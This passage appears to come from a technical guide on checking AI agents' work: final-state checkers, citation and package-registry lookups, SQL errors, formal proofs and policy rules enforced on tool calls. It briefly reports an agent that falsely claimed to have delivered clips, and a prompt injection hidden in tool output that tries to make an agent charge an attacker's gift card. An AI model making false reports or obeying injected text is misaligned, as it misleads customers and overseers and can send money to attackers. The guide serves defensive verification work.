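The final state also doesn't record what the agent said along the way. In a training task described in *EnvOpt* (2026), two agents tried to deliver audio clips before they had permission, and the tool blocked them. One apologised, and the other claimed to have delivered the clips. Both later got permission and completed the delivery, so a checker that read only the final state gave both full reward. A shop that wants to catch false promises to customers has to compare each message with the state when it was sent.

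A tool can return a valid response that contains wrong data. A rule can catch some of these errors, such as refunds that add up to more than the order's price. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), agents gave a wrong answer 70.1% of the time when they received a suspect number with a warning, and 1.7% of the time when the harness withheld the number.

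### Checkers that needed repair

*OpenComputer* shows that reading the state is valuable but takes work. On 120 desktop runs, its program matched human verdicts 113 times, and a model judge matched them 95 times. The benchmark has 1,000 tasks in 33 applications, and a coding agent wrote a separate program for each application. Each program reads the state from the most reliable source, such as a settings database, a saved file or the browser's debugging interface. The judge read the record of the tested agent's actions and examined screenshots from the steps that seemed relevant, and it could ask for more.

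Small mistakes were hard to see in those screenshots. One agent had to enter "alpha" and "beta" in two adjacent spreadsheet cells and typed both into the same cell. The result looked almost right on screen, but the error was obvious in the saved workbook.

The programs did not reach that accuracy at first, even though they had passed their own tests. *OpenComputer* ran an agent on 450 simple tasks and compared each program's verdicts with those of a model that had inspected the run. They disagreed on 159 tasks, and the program was at fault in 76 of them. A repair procedure that could change the program but not the task or the recorded run fixed 68 of the 76, most in one round. On the 120 runs with human verdicts, the programs' agreement with those verdicts rose from 85.2% to 94.1%. The judge matched the human verdicts on 95 of the 120 runs (79.2%), so even the unrepaired programs were more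 accurate, though by only six points.

One of the faults was in the checker for darktable, a photo editor. An agent had correctly tagged three photos, but the checker marked four of the ten criteria as failed. It looked for the tags in a database file where the current version of darktable no longer stored them, and it counted the resulting query error as a missing tag. It should have reported that it could not check, as Orzechowski and colleagues' program does when it lacks evidence.

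A model check was less accurate than the programs at judging the tasks, but it was useful for finding faults in the programs. It cannot reveal a fault where the model and the program make the same mistake. The comparison also favours programs somewhat, because the benchmark left out 17 tasks that a program could not fully check. One kind of diagram task, for example, required an arrow connecting two particular boxes. The program could confirm that the arrow existed but could not reliably determine what it pointed at. A model judge with a screenshot is the better choice for such a task.

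### Where rules and a judge agree

In *TimeWarp*, the two kinds of checker agreed on 99.87% of verdicts. Its web agents mostly had to return a short answer, such as a number, a name or a list. Both checkers compared that answer with a known correct one, so the judge did not have to work out the answer or guess at a hidden state.

The runs also contained few errors. They came from a strong agent with a plan that people had refined, and the judge marked 98.6% of them as correct. A program that accepted every run would have agreed with the judge almost as often as the rules did. The agreement rate shows that the rules rarely rejected a right answer, but it is little evidence of how many wrong answers either checker would accept.

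To avoid rejecting correct answers, the rules ignore accents, capitals and formatting, and treat "thirteen" and "13th" as 13. They also match whole words only, so "10" does not match "100". *TimeWarp* tested every set of rules on three correct answers with different wordings and three nearly correct ones. Rules covered 229 of the 231 goals, and the other two needed a judge because they required a subjective comparison.

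The benchmark's shopping site also lets a program check whether the agent placed an order. The site issues a unique confirmation code only after the order is complete, and the agent has to return that code, so it can't pass by just claiming to have bought something. A real shop can similarly have its payment system issue a reference number for each refund, and look up that number before the agent's reply goes to the customer.

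## Checking facts and references against databases

An agent that writes a research memo or a court filing cites papers, judgments and statistics that other organisations keep. Checking a reference means asking whether the cited item exists, whether details such as its authors and year match the record, and whether it supports the claim. A database lookup can answer the first question and most of the second, but a person or a model has to read the source to answer the third.

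*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) matches each kind of mistake with the check that catches it. A free lookup on CourtListener, a public collection of US court records, catches a case that does not exist. Catching a real case cited for a point it doesn't make requires reading it carefully. A case that a later court has overturned passes a simple lookup, because it exists and its details match. Catching this requires a citator, a database of how later courts have treated each decision.

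### One citation, three questions

Suppose an agent writes in a memo that 17% of the citations in AI survey papers lead nowhere, and cites İlter's *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), an audit of 50 survey papers on language models. A program can check the reference in five steps, much like those that İlter used in the audit:

1. Extract the identifier, such as a DOI (a permanent number for a publication), and the title, authors and year.
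2. Normalise them. Remove web prefixes and trailing punctuation, and treat "Ilter" and "İlter" as the same name.
3. Query the register that issues the identifier. If the reference has no identifier, or the identifier fails, search large indexes such as Crossref and OpenAlex for the title.
4. Compare the title, authors, year and venue with the record.
5. Record the outcome: the details match, they conflict, no record turned up, or the lookup itself failed.

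The comparison must allow for typing errors and changed subtitles. İlter accepted a title if it was at least 85% similar to the registered one, character by character, and every important word had a close counterpart. Without the second condition, two titles that differ only in their key term could match.

The memo's reference passes all of these checks. The preprint exists, and its title, author and year match. A program could even confirm the figure, because the abstract contains the words "17.0% of citations in 50 recent survey papers". But İlter mentions that figure, which comes from the first version of January 2026, in order to withdraw it. In the second version, of November, İlter traced it to faults in the audit program and found 13 invented references among 9,012, or 0.14%. The memo's claim is therefore wrong, although the quotation is accurate. A reader or a judge has to see the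 sentences around the quotation, in the latest version of the paper, to notice this.

### What "not found" means

İlter's first audit failed because it treated a failed lookup as evidence that a reference was invented. The program extracted citations from PDF files, where spaces often disappear, so a DOI could run into the next word and stop working. It also seems to have extracted fragments of tables as references. None of the 939 citations it labelled as phantoms was an invented reference, and the second audit automatically confirmed that 652 of them were real works. An agent pipeline can avoid most of these errors if the agent returns each reference as separate fields, so that it doesn't have to be extracted from a finished document.

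A lookup should have at least three outcomes: exists, absent and unknown. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) applied this rule to packages in PyPI and npm, the public registries for Python and JavaScript. A returned record meant the package existed, a "404" response meant it was absent, and anything else, such as a time-out, meant unknown. Churilov counted a name as absent only if two query methods agreed in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. *CiteAudit* (2026) applies a harsher rule, labelling a citation fake if the index has no matching entry.

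How much a missing entry proves depends on how complete the database is. Python's installer normally fetches packages from PyPI, so a package missing there cannot be installed in the usual way. No database lists every paper or court judgment. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, had models check 132 correct court citations that a CourtListener lookup did not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as invented. GPT-5 more often searched elsewhere before deciding, and flagged 25.0%.

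Scientific indexes have gaps too. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in papers from 2020 to 2025. The first pass found no match for 4.9% of them, more than twice the share they estimate to be invented in even the worst-affected collection. Removing non-academic sources and correcting badly extracted titles reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%. Zhao and colleagues then subtract the unmatched rate from before ChatGPT and count only the excess as invented.

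Ready-made reference checkers raise many false alarms. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tried five of them on 104 references that they had verified by hand:

| Checker | Faulty references missed, of 33 | Real references flagged, of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 1 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 2 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 4 | 28 |
| HalRef | 9 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 15 | 20 |

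At these rates, if 10 of 1,000 references were faulty, RefChecker would flag nearly all 10, along with about 500 good ones. The three test documents may be harder than average, but even with a tenth as many false alarms, most flags would be wrong.

How to handle a reference that the program cannot find therefore depends on who wrote it. An agent can supply another identifier or cite a different source, so rejecting its reference does little harm. When a journal or a court checks a person's references, a failed search is only a reason to look for the source by hand.

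### How many invented references a lookup catches

Models can invent a large share of the references they supply on request. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) measured rates between 14% and 95% across 13 models. Invented references are much rarer in the papers people post online. Zhao and colleagues estimate that in August 2025 they made up 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, a server for biology preprints, and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts work in social science and law. They are becoming more common, though. Badalova and Mayr cite an audit in *The Lancet* that found an invented reference in one of every 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023 and in one of every 277 in early 2026.

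The number of court cases with invented material may have started to fall. The researcher Damien Charlotin has logged 2,334 such cases, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). His quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 376 in the third, and he mostly credits better models and tools. Those figures include only the inventions that a court noticed. Liu and colleagues had eight generations of ChatGPT models draft legal documents and found no steady improvement. GPT-5.1 invented 6.57% of its case citations, compared with 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024.

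The simplest lookup tests whether a DOI leads anywhere, but it misses many invented references. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, GPT-4o gave DOIs for 33 invented references, and 21 of those DOIs led to real but unrelated articles. A program that also compares the cited title with the title of the linked article would catch those 21.

Comparing titles does not catch an invented reference that uses a real title. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026) confirmed 30 invented references in recent papers on computing education. Thirteen matched no publication, but the other 17 attached false authors to a real title. İlter's second audit has the same weakness because it compared authors only for references that had already failed the first check, so its rate of 0.14% may be too low. Of the 13 invented references it found,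 eight had come up as partial matches because their titles resembled real ones. One cited the Self-Refine paper with the correct identifier, but with invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title.

Comparing authors catches more of these hybrids but creates more work. Denny and colleagues' program flagged 1,278 references whose authors seemed to disagree with the register. In 450 cases, it had matched the reference to the wrong work, for example when a blog post and a paper had similar titles. Of the remaining 828, 229 were flagged because of errors in the register, such as the surname "Chesñevar" recorded as "Ches nevar". Another 225 had real errors in the author list, mostly missing names, and nearly all the rest were acceptable variants. Rejecting a reference only when no author matches would avoid many of these flags, but it would miss seven of the 17 hybrids. *Source or It Didn't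 Happen* (2026) proposes a reasonable compromise, in which fixed rules accept every citation whose fields all match and a model checks only the others.

### Registers that repeat an error

Invented references can enter the databases that programs search. Zhao and colleagues tracked bioRxiv preprints that were later published in journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. Corrections can be slow. Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026) concerns a paper that credited one of the site's cofounders with a nonexistent *Nature* article. Authors can also be fictitious. La Nación's *Un estudio detectó autores “fantasmas” de IA en publicaciones académicas* (2026) reports on a preliminary study that found 1,655 records crediting academic works to people who apparently don't exist.

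Zhao and colleagues' procedure accepts a title that is missing from the main indexes if Google Scholar shows several papers citing it, so it could pass a made-up reference that enough authors had copied. A stricter program would require a record from the publisher, court or registry that issued the item, and would treat citations by others as weaker evidence.

A related problem is that two people, companies or court cases can share a name. If a program finds a record for "Smith v. Jones", the record may be for a different case. The program should also match the volume and page for a court case, the company number for a company, or the account number for a customer.

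### Package names

Coding agents invent package names much as writing agents invent papers. Churilov collected 199,840 answers to programming questions from five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. Looking up a package in the registry before installation catches an invented name only if nobody has registered it yet. In an attack called *slopsquatting*, someone registers a name that models tend to invent and waits for agents or developers to install the package. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of 2,282 invented names, and at least one of those packages contained malware.

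Agreement between models can't replace a database lookup. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that requiring at least three models to give the same academic citation raised accuracy from 16.5% to 95.6%, which is useful when there is no database to check. But all five models in Churilov's study invented the same 104 package names, so agreement would not have caught those errors.

Churilov's earlier results overstated how often models invent package names, because they relied on outdated package lists from 2025 and also counted correct import names as inventions. (A Python programmer installs `opencv-python` but writes `import cv2`.) Checking the live registries and correcting such errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. For Claude Haiku 4.5, this removed 296 supposed inventions, including 189 correct import names and 51 packages that already existed when the model answered.

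The same confusion probably affects *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026), which combined a PyPI lookup with a small trained classifier that judges packages mainly by their number of maintainers and whether they link to GitHub. Of 179 flagged names, 90 existed on PyPI, and the paper concludes that a lookup alone would have missed half of the invented names. But 54 of those 90 flags are for names such as `pil` and `faiss`, the usual import names of well-known packages. Where the model had only written an import statement, the code may have been right.

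Their warning still holds for installation commands, since `pip install pil` does not install the Pillow package that a programmer would want. A company can catch most of these mistakes by checking package names against its own approved list and having a person review any name that isn't on it.

### Fact-checking by retrieval

Most statements in an agent's answer come without an identifier. To check them, a pipeline can split the answer into claims, search for evidence on each and judge whether the evidence supports it. FActScore did this in 2023 for biographies, using Wikipedia, and SAFE extended the method to Google Search in 2024. Newer systems use agents that choose their own searches. Only some of the steps are lookups:

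| Step | What does it | Where it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Split the answer into claims | Model | It drops a claim or a condition |
| Find sources | A search engine, with queries from a model | The right source is not in the index |
| Confirm quotations, dates and page numbers | Program | The stored text is incomplete |
| Judge whether the source supports the claim | Model | It accepts a passage on the right topic that makes a different point |
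| Combine the verdicts | Program | It counts "not found" as "false" |

Liu and colleagues planted citation errors in excerpts from court briefs and measured how well agents found them. GPT-5 found 58.2% of the errors from memory and 84.4% when it could search legal databases and the web, but only 40.8% of what it flagged was a planted error. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 found only 62.8% of the errors, but 76.1% of its flags were right. Roughly a quarter of all citations in the test contained an error. Ordinary briefs contain fewer errors, so a smaller share of the flags would be right.

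With search, GPT-5 caught 95.2% of altered quotations, 83.2% of misstated rulings and 52.8% of wrong page numbers. The agents did badly on page numbers because 19.9% of the opinions they retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. Commercial databases have that information, but the agents could not use them. With the data available, page numbers should be the easiest of the three to check, because they require no judgement.

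Some of GPT-5's other misses came from letting the model run the search. Liu and colleagues examined the invented cases, mismatched names and altered quotations that it overlooked. In 36.7% of these misses, it used up its 30 steps before verifying the citation, and another 30.6% came from unreliable behaviour such as stopping early. It repeated an identical citation lookup in 39.7% of the excerpts. To save the model steps, ordinary code could look up each citation once, compare the quotations character by character, and then give the model each retrieved passage and ask only whether it supports the claim.

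### Database queries that a model writes

Some facts are in a company's database, and an agent can get them by writing a query in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Suppose a manager asks how many customers received refunds for faulty headphones in October. If the agent searches for the refund reason "faulty" but the table stores "faulty_on_arrival", the query returns 0. If the agent counts refunds instead of customers, anyone with two refunds is counted twice. In both cases the database reports no error, because the query is valid SQL.

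Published examples are similar. *SQLens* (2025) describes a query that returned 0 when the right answer was 26. In *TAHOE* (2026), a query returned only one top result, although the user wanted to see ties.

Error messages from the database help a model fix queries that fail, but not queries that run and answer the wrong question. *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL* (2026) tested an agent on Chicago crime records. More explicit instructions raised the share of valid queries from 67.1% to 99.0%, but the agent still returned wrong results for four to six questions in every run. In *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 used error messages to repair all but one of its failed queries, excluding timeouts, but its errors of meaning remained.

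*Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) audited answers from four specialised models and found errors of meaning in 29% to 43% of them, most often a wrong filter. These shares probably overstate the error rate for all queries, because the audit concentrated on results that disagreed with a reference query. An estimated 17.5% of the 508 questions also had a suspect reference query. *DRL* (2026) points out that comparing results adds further errors, because a wrong query can return the right rows by luck on the test data, and a correct one can fail because it includes an extra column.

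Even a correct query can lead to a wrong answer. In the Chicago test, a model turned the query's result into a sentence. When the result was a single number, only 47% of the model's answers repeated it exactly. For longer results, the model was given only the first ten rows. Code can copy the number into the reply instead, as with a refund amount. If the code also prints the filters, a manager who receives a count of 0 can see that the query looked for "faulty" and ask whether the shop records it that way.

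## Checking with proof assistants, solvers and policy rules

A formal checker can cover every case at once, including inputs nobody has tried, while a test or database lookup checks one case at a time. Someone must first write down exactly what has to be true. The checker establishes only that statement, so an agent's proof can be valid even when the statement isn't what the user needed.

### A test and a proof for the same function

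Suppose an agent writes a function that returns the largest number in a list. A test might call it with [5, 3, 7] and expect 7, but a function that returns the last number in the list also passes.

A formal specification describes the right result for every non-empty list. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, it could look like this:

```dafny
method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
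  requires |nums| > 0
  ensures m in nums
  ensures forall n :: n in nums ==> n <= m
```

The `requires` line is the *precondition* that the list must not be empty. The `ensures` lines are the *postcondition* that the result must be in the list and that no number in the list may exceed it. The verifier tries to prove that every input meeting the precondition gives a result meeting the postcondition. It would reject the function that returns the last number, because [7, 3, 5] would give 5, and 7 is larger.

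Dafny uses a *constraint solver* for most of its reasoning. A constraint solver is a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of conditions or shows that none exist. To prove a postcondition, the solver looks for an input that breaks it. If it shows that there is none, the postcondition holds. If it runs out of time, the postcondition is neither proved nor disproved. *Path2Spec* (2026) notes that OpenJML, a verifier for Java, tends to run out of time on complex code.

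Lean is a *proof assistant*, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. A person or a model supplies the proof, and a small core program called the kernel confirms that each step follows. The reader can then skip the proof, however long, and read only the statement it proves.

Writing such proofs used to be much harder for models than satisfying a solver. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could write verified code from a specification. The success rate was 82% in Dafny and 27% in Lean, though the problems in the two languages differed.

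### Proofs that leave the result open

If the two `ensures` lines are missing, almost any function that returns a number will verify. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how often something like this happens. Following a published method, they had Claude Opus 4.7 write programs in Dafny, which a tool translated into Python. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of 1,640 samples. Only 1.9% of the accepted samples had a postcondition that referred to a named rule in the specification, and 94.7% had no postcondition. On two harder sets of tasks, the shares with such a reference were 2.7% and 2.3%.

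The prompt probably explains much of this. Its worked example had no postcondition, only expected outputs for sample inputs, which Dafny assumes are correct during verification and checks when the program runs. The verifier still proved basic properties, such as that each program terminates. Most of the programs were right, since 92.6% of all samples passed HumanEval's tests, but the proofs added little evidence that they were.

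A proof can be meaningful without naming a rule, because its postcondition can state the whole requirement directly, for example that the result is twice the input. A proof that does name a rule can be worthless if the rule is true of everything. The share of meaningful proofs could therefore be higher or lower than 1.9%, but no more than 5.3% of the accepted samples proved any postcondition.

Vempaty and colleagues illustrate two faults using a method meant to return the maximum of a list. In the first example, the specification contains a good rule called `MaxCorrect`, but the method has no postcondition and never refers to the rule, so the verifier accepts the method without checking whether it returns the maximum. In the second, the postcondition refers to `MaxCorrect`, but the rule requires only that the result be at least 0, so a method that returns 0 for [5, 3, 7] passes.

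A short program can catch a missing reference to a rule in under 10 milliseconds by searching the postcondition for the rule's name, but it cannot determine whether the rule is strong enough. Vempaty and colleagues built this check into their pipeline, which translates verified Dafny into Rust, and ran it on two sets of tasks. The pipeline fully verified 1,080 of 2,080 samples in the first set and 1,545 of 6,870 in the second. Of these verified samples, 11.48% and 14.82%, respectively, failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are a likely cause, but errors in the translation, the test harness or the tests could also have caused some of the failures.

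Passing the hidden tests didn't mean the specification was good either. On the second set, 1,316 verified samples passed the tests, but only 535 of them (41%) also passed a check of the specification, which included running the postcondition on known right and wrong outputs. For the rest, the tests may be better evidence than the proof that the code is correct.

A precondition can also make a proof empty. If the `requires` line demanded a list that is both empty and non-empty, no input would qualify, and any function would verify. *Beyond Type-checking* (Nair, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a specification that accepted none of the required inputs but still got a perfect score on tests of its postcondition. The researchers wrote it by hand to expose the gap, and did not measure how often models make this mistake.

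### Formal specifications for real repairs

HumanEval's tasks are short and self-contained, but a fix in SWE-bench Verified has to work inside a large project. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) had models write formal specifications for all 500 of that benchmark's repairs. Each specification covers only the functions the fix changes. *Axioms*, which the verifier accepts without proof, describe the other functions they call. One task concerns a plotting library that cut off the top of some histograms. Its specification requires a box that contains every point of the plot and touches the outermost point on each side.

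Before using the specifications, Ma and colleagues audited ordinary patches by Claude Opus 4.8. The model's patches passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of the tasks. For each passing patch, another model then tried to write a test that the patch would fail and the reference patch would pass. Patches for only 58.2% of the tasks survived. The audit therefore overturned 31.5% of the passing patches. The paper reports this share as 26.8%, which is actually the drop in percentage points.

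The audit's figure of 31.5% is well above the 20% and 7.6% that SWE-ABS and TestJack rejected on the same benchmark. It probably overstates how many patches were wrong, because the audit counted a difference from the reference patch as a fault, possibly even where the task left the behaviour open.

The table shows what happened when the agent had more to work with. Ranges cover three formal languages.

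| What the agent had | Passed the hidden tests | Also passed a stricter check |
|---|---|---|
| The task only | 85.0% | 58.2% (audit) |
| A verifier, and a formal specification it wrote itself | 83.8–85.6% | 84.0–85.4% (proof) |
| A correct specification in structured English | 97.8% | 80.0% (audit) |
| A correct formal specification and a verifier | 94.0–96.2% | 93.6–95.0% (proof) |

A correct formal specification raised the share of tasks solved by about ten points. Part of the gain came from learning which functions to change, since that information alone raised the share to 88.2%. The English specification did even better than the formal one on the hidden tests, so the gain on those tests came from knowing exactly what the fix had to do, not from the formal notation.

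The last column shows the formal version's advantage, since few patches failed the proof but many of those written from English failed the audit. The comparison isn't quite even, because a proof covers every input but only the functions in the specification, while the audit searched for any difference from the reference patch.

When the agent wrote its own specification, it solved no more tasks than before, and requiring a proof filtered out almost nothing. In a separate test of specification writing, a panel of models approved only 46% to 61% of the specifications, depending on the language. The most common fault, found in 37% to 52% of them, was leaving out part of the required behaviour. In the Django task where `escape()` and `urlize()` both had to change, a specification of `escape()` alone would have this fault, and an agent could prove that its patch met the specification and still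 break `urlize()`.

The models that wrote the correct specifications also had access to the reference patch and the hidden tests, which an ordinary project can't provide. A developer who wants the same benefit for a new repair has to work out the intended behaviour first.

### Writing the specification

Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, made it possible to measure specification writing by itself. Their benchmark has 189 programming tasks in Lean and scores the code, the specification and the proof separately. In one task, a function removes the element at a given position from an array, so that removing position 2 from [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] gives [1, 2, 4, 5] (positions start at 0). The reference postcondition has three parts:

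- The result is one element shorter.
- The elements before the position are unchanged.
- The elements after it have moved one place to the left.

Without the third part, [1, 2, 4, 4] would count as a right answer. A generated specification gets credit only if it rules out wrong results, accepts all the right ones, and sets the right precondition. This is often too hard to prove, so the benchmark mostly relies on test cases.

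*VeriScale* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on VERINA in May 2026, using both the original test cases and a much larger set. *VeriContest* (2026) ran a similar comparison on 300 competition problems in Rust. The table gives success rates for a single attempt.

| Task | VERINA, 2025 (o3) | VERINA, 2026 (GPT-5.5) | VERINA with more test cases (GPT-5.5) | *VeriContest* (GPT-5.5) |
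|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 72.6% | 96.8% | 86.2% | 97.0% |
| Specification | 52.3% | 68.8% | 44.4% | 57.0% |
| Proof | 4.9% | Not tested | Not tested | 14.7% |

GPT-5.5 wrote correct code far more often than a correct specification, and the larger set of test cases widened the gap. Bai and colleagues created many of the extra cases by writing wrong programs that satisfied earlier models' specifications, so the cases test for mistakes that models tend to make. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (2026) reached a higher score, 86.6% on the original VERINA, by splitting the task into requirements and repairing the specification one requirement at a time. But it relied on a trusted implementation to test against, which developers don't have before they write the code.

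Proofs have improved faster. *P³* (2026) reports that agents given the specification and able to use Lean while they worked produced an accepted program and proof for up to 74.6% of VERINA's tasks. The 14.7% on *VeriContest* is for harder problems and a single attempt. As agents get better at proofs, the errors that remain are more likely to be in the specification.

People also find specifications hard to write correctly. In late 2025, the company Harmonic ran its proving system on VERINA's reference programs and specifications, which at least two of the benchmark's creators had reviewed. According to Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code*, the system proved that 160 of the 189 programs met their specifications and that 23 did not. One of the 23 returns the most frequent numbers in a list, and its specification was wrong for cases where two numbers were equally common.

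*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audits another Lean benchmark, CLEVER, and reports that the reference specification is arguably wrong in 80 of 161 entries. Nair and colleagues describe one for the area of a triangle, where a misplaced condition leaves the result unrestricted whenever the base isn't zero. It would accept an area of 999 for a triangle with a base of 2 and a height of 3.

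### Turning a policy into rules for an agent

A company that wants to control an agent's actions often has a written policy to start from. For each rule that concerns tool calls, someone translates the sentence into a logical condition, and the harness tests that condition before it runs a call. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, give the example of an airline that forbids cancelling a reservation once the passenger has flown part of it. In slightly simplified notation, their rule is:

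∀ *c* ∈ Cancel, ∃ *d* ∈ NoFlown: *d* ≺ *c* ∧ *d*.id = *c*.id ∧ *d*.result = true

For every cancellation *c*, there must be an earlier call *d* to the tool that looks for flown flights. That call must be for the same reservation and must have found none. Without these two conditions, an agent could check one reservation and cancel another, or learn that the passenger had already flown and cancel anyway.

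The rule still has a gap, because if the agent checks on Monday and cancels on Wednesday, the passenger may have flown on Tuesday. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule language, written in Lean, that can limit how long ago an event may have happened and can require that a condition has held continuously since some event.

Their system allows a call only if it meets all of these conditions:

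- At least one rule permits the call.
- Every requirement that applies to it holds.
- No prohibition applies.
- Every piece of data that the rules need is present and readable.

The last condition prevents a missing record from counting as permission. The system reads the company's own data and a log of earlier events, so the agent can't satisfy a rule by claiming that the customer agreed. In one example, text hidden in a tool's output instructs the agent to charge a price difference to an attacker's gift card. The call fails because the customer has not confirmed the charge and the card is not on the account.

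Sankar and colleagues wrote 45 rules for simulated retail, airline and telecom service desks and tested agents built on five Qwen models. The agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls without the rules and none with them. The rules lowered task success only from 72.7% to 70.9% when the agent received the reason for each refusal.

The same rules define which calls are forbidden and block them, so the count of zero confirms that the blocking works but can't reveal a rule that is wrong or missing. A model judge that checked the agents' actions against the full written policy flagged 6.5% of the conversations with the rules in place and 9.7% without them. Some of those flags may be the judge's mistakes, but the rules covered only the part of the policy that a program can enforce on tool calls.

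Strict rules can also stop useful work. In one test, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the agents' success rate on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. The agents were allowed to read data but not change anything, so they failed most tasks that required a change.

He et al. reduce this loss by checking a plan before the agent acts. The agent writes its plan in a small formal language, and Dafny checks that every path through the plan obeys the rules and that the plan cannot get stuck. A second check runs at each call, in case the agent departs from the plan. If it blocks a call, the agent can look for another route in the plan. On 207 tasks with four models, no run broke an encoded rule, and agents completed on average 1.7 times as many tasks as with the best alternative method.

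### Checking the translation

A model can draft the rules, but it may get them wrong, as models often did with short requests in Chen and colleagues' experiment. A policy can be hundreds of lines long.

He and colleagues have a model write the first version, then check the policy clause by clause themselves to confirm that every enforceable rule about changing data has at least one formal counterpart. They write any missing counterparts by hand. This addresses the most common fault in *SWE-Proof*, which was that specifications covered too little.

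Sankar and colleagues also review and correct a model's draft by hand. Two of their final rules are stricter than the written policy, and those two account for 164 of the 1,702 calls the system stopped. If the company wants the policy enforced as written, those 164 calls were falsely rejected. A company that tightens a rule during translation should record the change, because a user who reads only the policy won't understand the refusal.

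Programs can catch some translation errors. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) translates an agent's instructions into Cedar, a language for access rules, and checks the draft against a schema generated from the tool definitions. This check can catch a rule that refers to a nonexistent field, but it would miss a refund limit written as €500 instead of €50. A critic also reviews the draft before the system accepts it.

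A solver can look for conflicts between two descriptions of the same process. *MANTRA* (2026) compares generated rules with a separate model of what each tool requires and changes. The solver Z3 then searches for a sequence of tool calls on which the two conflict. A conflict shows that at least one of them is wrong, but the solver won't detect a misreading of the policy that both share.

A company can also use a solver to check the consequences of its rules. Suppose the refund desk's rule allows any refund up to the price of the order, and the company wants to know whether the permitted refunds on one order can total more than its price. The solver would find a case where they do, such as two refunds of €80 on an €80 order. Once the rule subtracts earlier refunds from the limit, the solver can show that no such case remains. Someone who knows what the policy is meant to prevent has to choose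 what to check.

### When a formal statement is worth writing

A formal statement saves the most work when it is much shorter than the work it covers, because a person can check the statement and let the program check the rest. This works best in mathematics. Harmonic reports that its system produced machine-checked proofs that solve several problems posed by Paul Erdős, which had been open for decades. A mathematician who trusts the checker only has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

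Short programs are a poor case for formal proof, because reviewing the specification can take as much care as reviewing the code. The median specification in VERINA is four lines long, for nine lines of code, and the longest specification (62 lines) is longer than the longest program (38 lines). The function that splits a refund is also a poor case, because its two rules are about as long as its code and a property-based test already finds the lost cent.

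Larger changes can be more favourable for this method. Ma and colleagues extended it to SWE-bench Pro, where the fixes are about ten times as long as in SWE-bench Verified, but the specifications covered no more functions per task. The hard part was finding the few functions that mattered. For 22 of the 266 tasks, they could not produce a usable specification in any of the formal languages, mostly because the change only renamed or moved code.

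The requirements also have to stay the same long enough to justify the work of formalizing them. The 583 lines of Lean that Sankar and colleagues wrote apply to every conversation under the same policy, while a specification for one software repair covers only that repair. If a shop rewrites its exception for faulty items every month, someone has to translate and review the clause again each time.

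High stakes can justify a proof even when the statement to be proved is long. Engineers used formal verification for aircraft software and compilers long before language models could help, because even a rare failure can do great harm. A refund desk has less at stake, but it can still check calls to the tool that sends money more strictly than the text of a reply.

Even then, the desk may not need a proof assistant. Uddin and colleagues enforced 12 conditions for a retail agent in plain code. Sankar and colleagues compared their system with an agent that had no such rules, so their results don't show how much of the benefit came from Lean. For thirty simple refund rules, plain code with good tests is probably enough. A formal rule language becomes more useful when permission depends on the order of many earlier events, because the rule writers can't work through all the combinations by hand.

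## Writing a checker and testing it before relying on it

Even thirty simple refund rules have to be turned into code, and a language model now often writes that code. The model's mistakes become part of the checker and recur on every request, so the developer should look for them before using the checker.

### Building the test cases

Suppose a model has written a checker for the refund desk (an invented example). The checker lets a refund call through only if all of these conditions hold:

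- The order belongs to the customer.
- The refund and any earlier refunds on the order add up to no more than the price paid.
- The money goes back to the original payment method.
- The request came within 30 days of delivery, or within 90 days if a judge found that the item arrived faulty.

The developer collects right and wrong refunds, decides from the policy what the verdict on each should be, and only then runs the checker.

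| Test case | Right verdict | Fault that it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| €80 refund on an €80 order, on day 10 | Accept | The checker refuses everything |
| The same refund on day 30 | Accept | The deadline is a day too short |
| Faulty headphones on day 41 | Accept | The exception is missing |
| €50 refund on an €80 order, after an earlier €30 | Accept | The checker allows one refund per order |
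| Unwanted headphones on day 31 | Refuse | The deadline is a day too long |
| €80.01 refund on an €80 order | Refuse | The comparison rounds the amount |
| A second €80 refund on an €80 order | Refuse | The checker ignores earlier refunds |
| €80 refund to a gift card, after payment by bank card | Refuse | Nothing checks the payment method |
| €80 refund on another customer's order | Refuse | Nothing checks who owns the order |

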